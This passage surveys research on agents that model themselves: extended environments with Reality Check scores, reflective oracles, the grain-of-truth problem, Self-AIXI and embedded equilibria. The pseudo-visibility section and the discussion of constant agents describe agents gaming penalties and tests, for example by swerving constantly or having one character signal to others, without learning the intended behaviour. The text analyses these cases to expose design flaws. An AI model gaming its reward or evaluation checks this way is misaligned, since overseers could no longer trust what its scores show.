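The 2021 version does give scores, from a test on 25 equally weighted simple extended environments. Each agent also played a copy of each environment with the sign of every reward reversed. An agent that ignores its environment therefore scores 0 overall, because its losses in the copy cancel any lucky gains in the original, and vice versa. Each run lasted 100,000 steps, and the scores are averages over five random seeds.

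| Agent | Original score | Score with Reality Check |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same action | 0 | 0 |
| Simple | 0.757 | 0.715 |
| Q-learning | 0.540 | 0.572 |
| DQN | 0.517 | 0.607 |
| A2C | 0.615 | 0.637 |
| PPO | 0.070 | 0.333 |

All four standard learning algorithms improved. Alexander and colleagues warn against using the table to rank the algorithms, because they ran each with only one choice of settings.

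### High scores without self-knowledge

The best agent in the table is Simple, which takes the first available action that it has never been punished for taking after the current observation. It has no model of itself. Alexander and colleagues attribute its success to their environments' lack of sophistication.

In IgnoreRewards, Simple starts with the first action on its list. The copy never receives a punishment, so it always takes that action too, and Simple earns +1 every turn. In the opposite environment, Simple gets −1 on its first turn and moves to the second action. The copy stays with the first, so Simple earns +1 from then on. Simple does almost perfectly in both environments by avoiding actions for which it has been punished.

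An agent that always takes the same action does perfectly in all three environments described above. It would have done the same thing without rewards, with the history reversed, or with half the learning rate. It fails in the opposite environments, so those environments are needed to tell it apart from an agent that understands the rule. The CartPole experiments had no opposite versions. An agent that always used the same joystick would never have been penalized there and could have concentrated on balancing the pole.

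The Reality Check works because it brings the simulated copies of other agents closer to this constant behaviour. Alexander and colleagues argue that the check is itself self-reflective, because the agent has to consider what its earlier self would have done. But in actual play, the agent always finds that it would have done what it did, so the real agent learns nothing from the check. The benefit comes from the frozen copy in the simulations, whose behaviour is easy to predict even for an agent that doesn't know it is being simulated.

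The Reality Check can't help in Tempting Button, the environment where pushing a button brings a reward but a policy of pushing loses more. On turns without a button, the environment simulates the agent on the real history with a button added to the latest observation. The agent took all the actions in that history, so the history passes the check and the copy behaves normally. The check also changes nothing in any Newcomblike decision process, including Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus, because these respond only to hypothetical histories that differ from the real one in the latest observation.

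The 2021 version includes a Newcomb environment in which standard agents quickly learned to one-box. This doesn't require self-knowledge either. The agents were semi-deterministic, so the environment's copy of them predicted their actual actions, and one-boxing had earned them more reward.

Another environment in the library, SelfRecognition, tests self-knowledge more directly. It shows the agent statements such as "If this observation were 0, you would take action 1" and rewards it for judging them correctly. But an agent whose behaviour has settled could learn the right answer to each statement by trial and error. It would then have accurate information about itself without needing to work out what it would do in each hypothetical case.

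### The choice of universal machine

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the universal machine, the reference computer that runs the programs. Switching to another machine changes the complexity of any string by at most a fixed number of bits. But a ten-bit difference can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024, which may be enough to reverse the ranking of two agents.

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that any computable policy, even one of doing nothing, can score as close to the maximum as we like on the original measure if we choose the right universal machine. AIXI gets the highest possible score on the machine that defines it, but can score close to zero on another. One of their examples puts 99.9 per cent of the weight on an environment where the first action leads either to the maximum reward forever or to no reward forever,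 so every policy scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action.

Alexander and colleagues accept that their measure has the same problem. Whether the Reality Check raises an agent's score depends on which environments have the most weight. It would lower the score if most of the weight were on environments that punish an agent when its copy freezes. They regard such environments as contrived and think a natural universal machine would favour the Reality Check, but add that no one knows what makes a universal machine natural.

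The 2021 version conjectures that the Reality Check improves most standard agents on average across all extended environments. The published version limits this conjecture to environments that may simulate the agent on impossible histories.

### What is proved about models

Stronger results exist for models of the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. It also gives an algorithm for extracting that model from the agent's policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to agents that see only part of the environment's state.

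Alexander and colleagues argue informally for self-models but do not prove a theorem of this kind. Such a theorem would need a set of environments varied enough that no agent could do well in all of them by making its hypothetical behaviour trivial.

To show that good performance requires a self-model, we would also need a definition of a model that excludes trivial ones. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But the observer attributes this model to the agent, and the model may be trivial. We could similarly say that an agent with only one possible action has a perfect model of itself, but this would explain nothing about how it earns its rewards.

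### Players that characters pretend not to see

*Pseudo-visibility* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2022) proposes using extended environments to train computer-controlled video game characters. A pseudo-visible player is one that these characters can see but have an incentive to ignore. During training, the environment checks what the character would have done if the player were erased from its view. If the character's real action is different, the environment subtracts a penalty $q$ from its reward.

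Unlike with true invisibility, a character can decide that reacting is worth the penalty. Suppose a guard loses 100 points if the player steals a treasure, and the penalty $q$ is 10. If reacting would certainly prevent a theft, the guard should react once the chance of a theft is above 10 per cent. A larger $q$ would raise this threshold.

Characters might also find ways around the penalty. A street racer might swerve constantly, so that it can cut off a pseudo-visible player by doing what it would have done anyway. Like a constant agent, it would avoid the penalty by adjusting its hypothetical behaviour. One soldier in a group might point at the player so that the others can open fire. Only the soldier that points would incur the penalty, because the others would still see it pointing after the environment erased the player.

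The Reality Check wouldn't help these characters, because the environment changes only their latest observation. Alexander and Pedersen therefore describe a different modification that gives the agent information about itself. Whenever a pseudo-visible player is in view, a wrapper around the agent erases the player from the image, computes the action the agent would then take, and adds that action to the real observation. The agent then only has to learn that departing from the suggested action brings a penalty of $q$. They argue informally that this should help any agent that performs well in ordinary random environments, but report no experiments.

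Such information wouldn't be enough in Tempting Button. Suppose that on each turn without a button, a wrapper added to the agent's observation whether it would have pushed one. A value learner could then predict its reward on those turns perfectly. But pushing would still have the higher action value whenever a button appeared, so the learner would keep pushing. To do better, it would also need to compare policies, as do the methods described earlier that measure the environment's response.

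### Related experiments

Research on language-model agents often uses "reflection" in a different sense. *BenchTrace* (2026), for example, tests whether agents can detect, locate and diagnose their own past failures and then avoid similar mistakes, whereas extended environments respond to what an agent would do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), covered in a later section, is closer to extended environments because its agents predict their own future actions.

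An experiment with people used a task similar to the one in IgnoreRewards. In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, 1,001 adults played Battleship or Hangman after seeing the solution, and tried to play as if they hadn't seen it. They needed about as many guesses as people who didn't know the solution. They also reproduced subtler patterns, such as the effect of uncertainty on how long a decision takes, and other people couldn't tell that they were pretending. IgnoreRewards requires more than this broad similarity, because it gives reward only when each action is exactly the one that this particular agent would have taken.

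## How can agent and environment predict each other without contradiction?

So far, the environment has done most of the predicting. It simulates the agent, and the agent learns from the rewards it receives. An agent that plans ahead also needs to predict the environment, and an accurate model of the environment has to include its simulation of the agent.

Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem has the predictor's source code and runs it to find out whether the opaque box is full. The predictor simulates the agent to see which boxes it takes. The simulated agent runs the predictor's code again, and so on. None of these runs ever finishes, however fast the computer is, so the predictor never predicts and the agent never chooses.

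A device that returned correct predictions immediately would avoid this regress, but it would lead to a contradiction. A program can contain its own source code, so it can use the device to predict its own next action and then do the opposite, making any prediction wrong.

An agent may have good reason to behave like this contrary program. In Death in Damascus, an agent that knows Death will be in Damascus goes to Aleppo. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the example of Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both are deterministic programs and each can predict the other, no pair of choices is consistent, because the loser would have foreseen the loss and switched.

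Giving the players a halting oracle doesn't solve the problem. This hypothetical device can determine whether any ordinary program will ever finish, so a player who has it can predict ordinary programs. But the opponent may have a halting oracle too, and the device doesn't work on programs that use it.

### Why AIXI can't model an equal

AIXI plans over a mixture of all computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can even produce a series of guesses that converges to AIXI's choices, although a program can do this for a version of AIXI that accepts slightly less than the best expected reward. The mixture therefore contains no environment that computes what AIXI would do in every situation. In a simple problem, AIXI may still find a computable hypothesis that fits, such as that the opaque box is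 always empty, but it is not guaranteed to.

*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) traces the problem to Solomonoff induction, the prediction method on which AIXI is based. Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit of a sequence by considering every program that might be producing the sequence, giving shorter programs more weight. Some of these programs run forever without producing another bit, so the method needs a halting oracle to avoid waiting for them. But the programs it considers have no halting oracle, so it can't be one of them. A predictor of this kind always needs more computing power than its environment. Two such predictors therefore can't predict each other, since each would need more computing power than the other.

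Joint AIXI doesn't escape the problem, because its action sequence is not computable either, as Wyeth (2025) notes in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*.

### An oracle that may answer at random

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano's solution is a reflective oracle. A query to it consists of a program $M$ and a fraction $p$ between 0 and 1, and asks whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. The program may toss coins, and it may also call this same oracle. Three rules govern the answers:

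- If the probability is greater than $p$, the oracle always answers yes.
- If the probability is less than $p$, the oracle always answers no.
- If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose at random with any odds.

Each call is independent, so in the third case a program that asks the same question twice may get different answers.

Now let $M$ be the contrary program. It queries the oracle on whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let $x$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes. Then $M$ outputs 1 with probability $1-x$.

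- If $x$ is below one half, $M$ outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle then has to answer yes always, which contradicts $x$ being below one half.
- If $x$ is above one half, $M$ outputs 1 less than half the time. The oracle then has to answer no always, which is again a contradiction.
- If $x$ is exactly one half, $M$ outputs 1 exactly half the time. The oracle may then answer as it likes, so answering yes half the time is allowed.

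Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query by tossing a fair coin. If the threshold is 0.3 instead, the same argument shows that the oracle answers yes 70 per cent of the time and the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3. In both cases, a yes answer is strictly speaking false, because the probability only equals the threshold. The definition allows this error to avoid the contradiction.

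A program can use the oracle to estimate any other program's output probability by repeatedly halving an interval. If the true value is 0.7, the oracle answers that it is above 0.5, below 0.75 and above 0.625, so the value is between 0.625 and 0.75. The estimate can be as precise as we like, but the oracle's random answers prevent a program from determining the value exactly (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*). A contrary program would need the exact value to prove the oracle wrong.

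The rules also cover programs that may never finish. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for thresholds below 0.5 and no for thresholds above 0.8. In between, it can switch from yes to no at any point, say at 0.6. Other programs that consult the oracle will treat this one as if it output 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. The oracle has in effect divided the 0.3 probability of running forever between the two outputs, so Solomonoff induction no longer has to wait for programs that never produce an output.

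### Why such an oracle exists

The contrary program is only one of infinitely many, and the oracle has to be consistent for all of them at once. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this is possible with an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, the fixed-point theorem that Bell and colleagues used to show that continuous NDPs have ratifiable policies. The proof goes roughly as follows:

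1. Start with a complete set of guesses. It contains a probability of answering yes for every query and a probability of outputting 1 for every program.
2. Revise the answers to fit the programs. If the guess for a program is above the threshold, the new answer is yes, and if it is below, the new answer is no. If the two are equal, any probability of yes is allowed.
3. Revise the guesses for programs by looking one step of computation ahead. If a program is about to toss a fair coin, its new value is the average of the values for the two ways it might continue. If it is about to call the oracle, the average is weighted by the guessed probability of yes.
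4. A set of guesses that can pass through both revisions unchanged is a reflective oracle.

Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such a set exists if the permitted revisions include every mixture of themselves and don't change abruptly as the guesses change. The oracle's freedom at the threshold ensures both conditions. If the oracle had to answer no whenever the probability equalled the threshold, its answer would jump from no to yes as the probability rose past that point, and it would have no consistent answer about the contrary program.

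The proof doesn't show how to find the oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, constructed one that is limit-computable, meaning that some program produces a series of guesses that converges to the right answer, although we may never know how close the current guess is. For example, whether a program halts is limit-computable, because we can run the program and guess "no" until it stops, then "yes", but we can't tell whether a "no" is final.

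Their algorithm builds the oracle in stages. At stage $k$, it answers the first $k$ queries on a fixed list, to a precision of $2^{-k}$. It then runs the programs in those queries for $k$ steps and checks whether the answers are consistent with the results so far. If they are, it tries to extend them to stage $k+1$. If no consistent extension exists, it goes back and changes earlier answers. Each stage has finitely many options, so the algorithm can return to it only finitely many times, and every answer converges.

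Because a limit-computable reflective oracle exists, no program can use reflective oracles in general to decide which programs halt. If one could, another program could use it to calculate the limit-computable oracle's answer about itself, instead of querying the oracle, and then reliably do the opposite.

### Choosing an action with one query

An agent with a reflective oracle can find the better of two actions even if its environment contains other agents with the same oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues scale all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. Let $u(1)$ and $u(0)$ be the payoffs that the agent's model of the world predicts for its two actions. The agent constructs a program $E$ that outputs 1 with probability

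$$\tfrac12\big(u(1) - u(0) + 1\big),$$

averaged over any randomness in the payoffs. This is above one half if action 1 is better in expectation and below one half if action 0 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether it is above one half, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. If the actions are equally good, the answer may be random, and then so is the agent's choice.

In Matching Pennies, let $r$ and $s$ be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. If winning is worth 1 and losing 0, the first player's program $E$ outputs 1 with probability $s$, and the second player's program outputs 1 with probability $1-r$. If $s$ were above one half, the first player would always choose heads. The second would then always choose tails, so $s$ would be zero, which is a contradiction. Ruling out the other cases in the same way leaves only $r = s = \tfrac12$. The oracle's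 random answers make both players randomise, even though neither set out to.

This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it.

### The grain-of-truth problem

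Those agents know each other's programs, but the players that the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied in 1993 have to learn how their opponents play. Each player is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each strategy an opponent might use, updates these probabilities after every round, and plays a best response to its current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that in an infinitely repeated game, the players eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium if each prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the opponents actually use.

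This condition is hard to meet because the opponents are also playing best responses to their own beliefs. The class of strategies must therefore contain the best responses to beliefs about that class. Leike and colleagues give a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in their class cooperates until a certain round or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best response is also in the class. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may no longer be in the class.

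Leike and colleagues' solution is the class of all strategies that a program can compute with access to a given reflective oracle. This class contains every computable strategy. It also contains a weighted mixture of all its strategies, which represents a player's uncertainty about its opponent, and the best response to that mixture, because a program can compute both by querying the oracle. The same construction works for environments and gives reflective AIXI, an agent whose hypotheses can include other reflective AIXIs.

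The reflective-oracle class doesn't satisfy an assumption behind John Nachbar's earlier theorems, which had suggested that no rich class could have a grain of truth. The assumption is that for every randomised strategy in the class, the class contains a deterministic one that only takes actions the randomised one might take. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy that goes through the list of all programs and in each round acts contrary to the next one, so every deterministic strategy in the class eventually takes an action that this strategy avoids.

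In another argument, Dean Foster and Peyton Young add small random amounts to the payoffs of Matching Pennies. The two actions are then almost never equally good, so rational players don't randomise, and without randomising they can't predict each other and also play best responses. Wyeth and colleagues reply that arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs fall outside their countable class. The oracle can also make the two actions exactly equal in value, because it decides how to complete the programs in a player's prior that may never finish.

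### Who converges, and when?

What the players reach depends on what they know at the start and how they explore.

| What the players know | How they choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The game and each other's strategies | Best response | A Nash equilibrium from the start |
| The repeated game, but not each other's strategies | Bayesian, with a prior over the whole class | Play eventually stays close to an approximate Nash equilibrium |
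| Neither | Bayesian | May never approach an equilibrium |
| Neither | Thompson sampling | The probability that each player is close to a best response goes to 1 |

The second row is Kalai and Lehrer's setting, where players know their own payoffs and see each other's actions. Leike and colleagues stated that their class satisfies the conditions of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues proved this and also showed that the players don't need to know that their opponents are Bayesian.

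Leike and colleagues use Matching Pennies to show how Bayesian players can fail if they don't know the game. One player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always chooses heads, so the first wins two rounds in three. The second could win every round by choosing the opposite of the first player's pattern. But each player's prior makes it nearly certain that any departure from its current behaviour would bring zero reward forever, so neither experiments or learns that this belief is wrong. Both priors contain a grain of truth, but this helps a player only if it collects the evidence needed to discover the truth.

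Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. This explores enough to achieve the result in the last row, even for players who don't initially know that other players exist. The result covers only situations that arise, because the players can't learn how others would respond in situations they never reach. Leike and colleagues prove that limit-computable strategies can achieve this result in any computable game.

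### What such an agent does in Newcomb's problem

With a reflective oracle, the predictor in Newcomb's problem can forecast the agent without running it. It can use a procedure that Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor apply to programs that may never finish:

1. Toss a fair coin, and ask the oracle whether the agent one-boxes with probability greater than one half.
2. If the coin lands heads, use the answer as the forecast.
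3. If it lands tails, move the threshold up to 3/4 after a yes or down to 1/4 after a no, and repeat with ever smaller moves.

If the agent one-boxes with probability $p$, this forecasts one-boxing with probability $p$, as in the version of the problem used throughout.

The agent, in turn, has a correct model of the predictor. To evaluate an action, it replaces its own output with that action and leaves the rest of the world as it is, including the predictor's query about its program. One-boxing is then worth $10p$ and two-boxing $5 + 10p$. If we divide by 15 to bring the payoffs between 0 and 1, and call one-boxing action 1, the program $E$ outputs 1 with probability

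$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{10p}{15} - \frac{5+10p}{15} + 1\right) = \tfrac13.$$

The $p$ cancels, so every reflective oracle must answer no. The agent two-boxes. The predictor predicts this and leaves the opaque box empty, so both predictions are correct and the agent gets 5.

In Death in Damascus, the agent's program $E$ is the contrary program. The agent stays when the oracle answers yes to the query about $E$, and if it stays with probability $p$, then $E$ outputs 1 with probability $1-p$. The only consistent solution is $p = \tfrac12$, which is also the best policy.

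In both problems the agent follows the only ratifiable policy. Fallenstein and colleagues note that their condition on the oracle resembles ratifiability. The result also agrees with Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, who find that a reflective AIXI roughly plays a Nash equilibrium once it has learned that its world contains others like it. If we treat the predictor as a player who wants to forecast correctly, Newcomb's problem has only one equilibrium, in which the agent two-boxes and the predictor forecasts two-boxing.

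The agent two-boxes because of its model of the world, not because of the oracle. If the model instead changes the predictor's forecast to match each action the agent considers, one-boxing is worth 10 and two-boxing 5, so $E$ outputs 1 with probability 2/3 and the oracle must answer yes. A reflective oracle thus lets the agent contain an accurate model of its predictor, but it does not settle the choice between causal decision theory and its rivals.

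Repeating the problem can change the outcome even for a causal agent. Suppose the predictor makes a new forecast each round, given the history so far, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent's policy is to one-box until it has two-boxed once, and to two-box from then on. If the agent keeps one-boxing, it finds a full box every round, for a discounted total of 100. If it two-boxes once, it gets 15 that round but only 5 in each later round, for a total of 60. One-boxing is therefore the best response to a predictor that forecasts this policy.

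Always two-boxing is also consistent and gives a total of 50. Some reflective oracles lead to one-boxing and others to two-boxing. One-boxing requires a discount factor of at least one half. It works because two-boxing at one step affects the contents of later boxes, just as actions have later effects in an ordinary environment.

### Which oracle, and who has access to it?

Many reflective oracles satisfy the definition equally well. One game described earlier, in which the agent scores by matching the choice of an opponent who samples from the agent's policy, has three ratifiable policies. Each is consistent with some reflective oracle, so the agent earns 2, 1 or 2/3 depending on its oracle. Wyeth suggests that agents playing against copies of themselves would probably need a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle, but has not studied this.

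The choice of oracle can also introduce arbitrary information, because an oracle can assign any output probabilities to a program that never halts. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that every probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle. Only some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so the results about approximation require one of those.

Even then, the computation is far beyond any real machine. At stage 10 of Leike and colleagues' search, there are about $10^{30}$ possible sets of answers to the first ten queries, and the algorithm may still revise the set it selects. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor acknowledge that reflective oracles don't exist in the real world. Real predictors will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts, such as the output of another predictor's program. Players with limited computing power can instead stop the regress after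 a fixed number of nested simulations, as a later section describes.

The convergence results also require all players to use the same oracle. Suppose two players each get 2 if both choose $a$, 1 if both choose $b$, and 0 if they choose differently. If one has an oracle under which both choose $a$, and the other has an oracle under which both choose $b$, their choices differ and they get 0. Each oracle is consistent by itself but wrongly predicts the other player. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that separate players share an oracle, although they speculate that the assumption might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

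They consider the assumption sensible for a single agent that uses one oracle to model both itself and its environment. The environment then doesn't need to consult the oracle. The convergence results should still hold as long as a program with access to the oracle could reproduce the environment.

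## What does an agent do that predicts itself along with the world?

An agent with a reflective oracle can query it for correct predictions about itself. An agent could instead learn to predict itself from experience, the same way it learns to predict its environment. Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues described such an agent, Self-AIXI, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023).

AIXI chooses an action by searching through everything it might do afterwards. Self-AIXI replaces this search with a prediction of its own behaviour. It uses a mixture of possible environments to predict percepts and a separate mixture of possible policies to predict its own actions. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that a policy gains weight in the policy mixture when it predicts the agent's actions accurately. To evaluate an action, Self-AIXI assumes it will take that action now and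 then act as the policy mixture predicts.

At first, the agent in effect plans one step ahead. But its history soon contains many actions chosen this way, and the policy mixture learns to predict them. Planning one step on top of those predictions is as good as planning two steps ahead. Once the mixture has learned to predict those two-step choices as well, the agent is in effect planning three steps ahead, and so on.

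Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually acts as AIXI would, given certain assumptions. One is that the policy mixture gives positive weight to Self-AIXI's own policy. Satisfying this assumption is the grain-of-truth problem again, applied to the agent itself instead of its opponents. Wyeth and colleagues solved it the same way, with a reflective oracle.

Another assumption is that, after an unusual action, the agent's forecast of its own behaviour is not much further from optimal than it normally is. Catt and colleagues conjectured that all reasonable sets of hypotheses satisfy this condition. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues disproved the conjecture in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. For some choices of universal machine, there is a computable environment in which Self-AIXI never converges to the policy that its own beliefs imply is best, even though those beliefs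 give weight to the truth. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) avoids this problem by making Self-AIXI explore at random with a small probability, and proves that this version is close to optimal in the long run.

Self-AIXI still treats itself as separate from its environment. Its actions change only its beliefs about its policy, and its percepts change only its beliefs about the environment. So in Newcomb's problem, it learns nothing about what is in the opaque box by considering one-boxing. If it knows that its choice can't affect the contents, it two-boxes.

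### Universes that contain the agent

Meulemans and colleagues replace the two mixtures with one. Each hypothesis in it is a universe, which gives a probability to every history of actions and percepts, and so describes the agent and its environment together. If universe $\lambda$ has weight $w(\lambda)$, the mixture gives a history $h$ the probability

$$\rho(h) = \sum_\lambda w(\lambda)\,\lambda(h).$$

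The agent updates the weights after each of its own actions as well as each percept. Joint AIXI does this too, but no hypothesis in its mixture computes Joint AIXI's own policy.

An example adapted from the paper shows what the single mixture adds. Suppose the agent believes it is in one of two universes, each with probability 0.5. In the one-boxing universe, it one-boxes with probability 0.9, and the opaque box is full with probability 0.9. In the two-boxing universe, both probabilities are 0.1. Within each universe, the agent's action and the contents of the box are independent.

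If the agent one-boxes, it is probably in the one-boxing universe. The probability of a full box is then

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82,$$

compared with 0.18 if it two-boxes. With 10 or nothing in the opaque box and 5 in the transparent one, one-boxing is worth 8.2 and two-boxing 6.8. An agent that splits each universe into a policy and an environment, and keeps separate beliefs about the two, thinks the box is full with probability 0.5 whatever it does. It values one-boxing at 5 and two-boxing at 10.

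To choose a policy $\pi$, the agent keeps the mixture's predictions of percepts and replaces the predictions of its own actions with $\pi$:

$$\rho^\pi(a_1 e_1 \ldots a_t e_t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_k)\,\rho(e_k \mid h_k a_k),$$

where $h_k$ is the history before action $a_k$ and $e_k$ is the percept that follows it. The policy with the highest expected discounted reward under $\rho^\pi$ is the embedded best response. This calculation requires a prediction for every possible action, so the mixture must give positive probability to every finite history. Meulemans and colleagues call this condition a grain of uncertainty. Including a single universe where everything happens at random is enough to satisfy it.

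The agent chooses actions by the action-evidential rule of Everitt and colleagues. Meulemans and colleagues chose this rule partly because it makes new kinds of cooperation possible. It also matches how current sequence models work, since they estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily treat an action as set from outside. A version of the agent that needs less computation plans only $k$ steps ahead and then relies on its forecast of its own behaviour, as Self-AIXI does.

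If the mixture gives positive weight to the true universe, its predictions of both actions and percepts converge to the truth. But the true universe includes the agent, whose choices depend on its prior. A different prior may lead to different choices, which would change the universe that the prior has to include. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the true environment does not depend on the agent's prior.

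The example with two universes does not meet this condition, because both hypotheses describe the agent as a biased coin when it is following a rule. If the agent one-boxes in the first round and finds the box full, it two-boxes in the second, much like the alternating agent in the earlier section on evidence. To keep one-boxing, it needs hypotheses in which a change in its behaviour comes with a change in the prediction.

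### Functional similarity

Meulemans and colleagues measure how strongly a prior links the agent to the rest of the world. For a universe that combines policy $\pi$ with environment $\nu$, the degree of functional similarity is

$$S = \log_2 \frac{w(\pi, \nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}.$$

Here $w(\pi,\nu)$ is the weight of that universe, $w(\pi)$ is the total weight of all universes with the same policy, and $w(\nu)$ is the total weight of all universes with the same environment. In the example, all three weights are one half, so $S$ is 1 bit. If the agent instead gave a weight of one quarter to each of the four combinations of policy and environment, $S$ would be 0. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if $S$ is 0 for every universe, the agent behaves exactly like one with separate beliefs about itself and its environment.

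Such links can arise because agents have a common origin, like copies of one AI model or organisms with the same genes. They can also arise when agents independently find the same solution to a problem.

A prior that favours short programs creates these links without anyone adding them by hand. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 bits to describe. A predictor that runs a copy of the agent takes the same 1,000 bits and perhaps 200 more, so describing the two separately takes 2,200 bits. A program for the whole universe can describe the agent once and use the description twice, so it needs only about 1,200. The functional similarity is roughly the number of bits saved, here about 1,000.

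Meulemans and colleagues prove that the Solomonoff prior contains such links for any choice of universal machine, and that there is no upper limit to their strength. Their proof does not establish how much weight the prior gives to the hypothesis that a particular opponent resembles the agent, and that weight determines the agent's choice in a given game.

The links also help with prediction. Averaged over the prior, an agent that takes them into account predicts at least as well as one that ignores them. For example, it can use its knowledge of itself to predict how a similar agent will act in a situation new to both. But $S$ counts any link in the prior, even one between agents that work quite differently. An agent may also learn more slowly in a universe that lacks the links it expected.

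### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In the version that Meulemans and colleagues use, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, which earns each of them 1. But two copies that run the same deterministic program on the same input always make the same choice. An agent that knows this and reasons evidentially expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

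Meulemans and colleagues then consider two identical agents that don't know they are identical. The agents play repeatedly but care only about the current round, so neither cooperates to avoid retaliation. Each considers two hypotheses:

- With prior probability $\alpha$, the other player follows the same policy as the agent.
- Otherwise, the other player's policy is an independent draw from the same prior over deterministic policies.

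Cooperating earns the agent 1 more if the other player is a copy (2 instead of 1) and 1 less if not. The agent therefore cooperates only if it assigns more than 50% probability to the other player being a copy.

Both agents start with the same beliefs, so they always make the same choice, and each match is evidence that they are copies. Let $m$ be the prior probability that a policy drawn at random would have made all the choices so far. The probability that the other player is a copy is then

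$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m}.$$

As an illustration, suppose $\alpha = 0.1$, and $m = 0.05 + 0.95 \times 2^{-k}$ after $k$ rounds in which both defected.

| Rounds of mutual defection | $m$ | Probability that the other player is a copy | Advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.17 | −0.65 |
| 2 | 0.288 | 0.28 | −0.44 |
| 3 | 0.169 | 0.40 | −0.21 |
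| 4 | 0.109 | 0.504 | +0.01 |

The agents defect four times and then cooperate forever, because each further match makes the copy hypothesis more likely. If $\alpha$ were below about 0.048, they would always defect. In this example $m$ never falls below 0.05, the prior probability that a policy always defects against a defector, so the evidence from matching defections would never be strong enough to make them cooperate.

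The same calculation applies to Newcomb's problem if the predictor forecasts each choice by running the agent's policy. One-boxing is better than two-boxing by 5 if the predictor runs the agent's policy and worse by 5 if it runs an independent one. With the same prior, the agent two-boxes for four rounds, finds the opaque box empty each time, and one-boxes from then on.

As explained earlier, an evidential learner that regards itself as a coin with a fixed bias ends up two-boxing. An agent that predicts itself along with the world has hypotheses that include policies that one-box for 100 rounds and then two-box in the next. When it considers two-boxing, it shifts its weight to those policies, and under the copy hypothesis the predictor is following one of them too. The agent's choice therefore remains evidence about the prediction even as the agent learns about itself.

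The agent can be wrong about the other player. Against an opponent that always defects, it sees both players defect for four rounds and cooperates in the fifth, where it gets 0 and the opponent gets 3. This mismatch rules out the copy hypothesis, and the agent defects from then on.

### Embedded equilibria

To generalise this result, Meulemans and colleagues define two equilibrium concepts. In a **subjective embedded equilibrium**, each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own mixture, and each mixture correctly predicts what happens. In the approximate version, the predictions may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$.

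If both twins always cooperate, correct predictions give defection a probability of zero, so an agent considering defection cannot condition on it. The exact definition therefore uses a sequence of mixtures that give every action a small positive probability, and takes the limit as that probability shrinks. Suppose each mixture gives probability $1-\delta$ to both cooperating and $\delta$ to both defecting. However small $\delta$ is, defection by one twin implies defection by the other, so mutual cooperation is a subjective embedded equilibrium.

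In an **embedded equilibrium**, all agents use the same rule for how the others would act if one agent did something it never does. In a Nash equilibrium, the rule is that the others' policies stay the same, so every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for that rule. Suppose twins always cooperate and that, under their rule, if one defected, the other would defect with probability $s$. Defecting would then earn $s + 3(1-s) = 3 - 2s$ on average. Mutual cooperation earns 2, so it is an embedded equilibrium if $s$ is at least one half.

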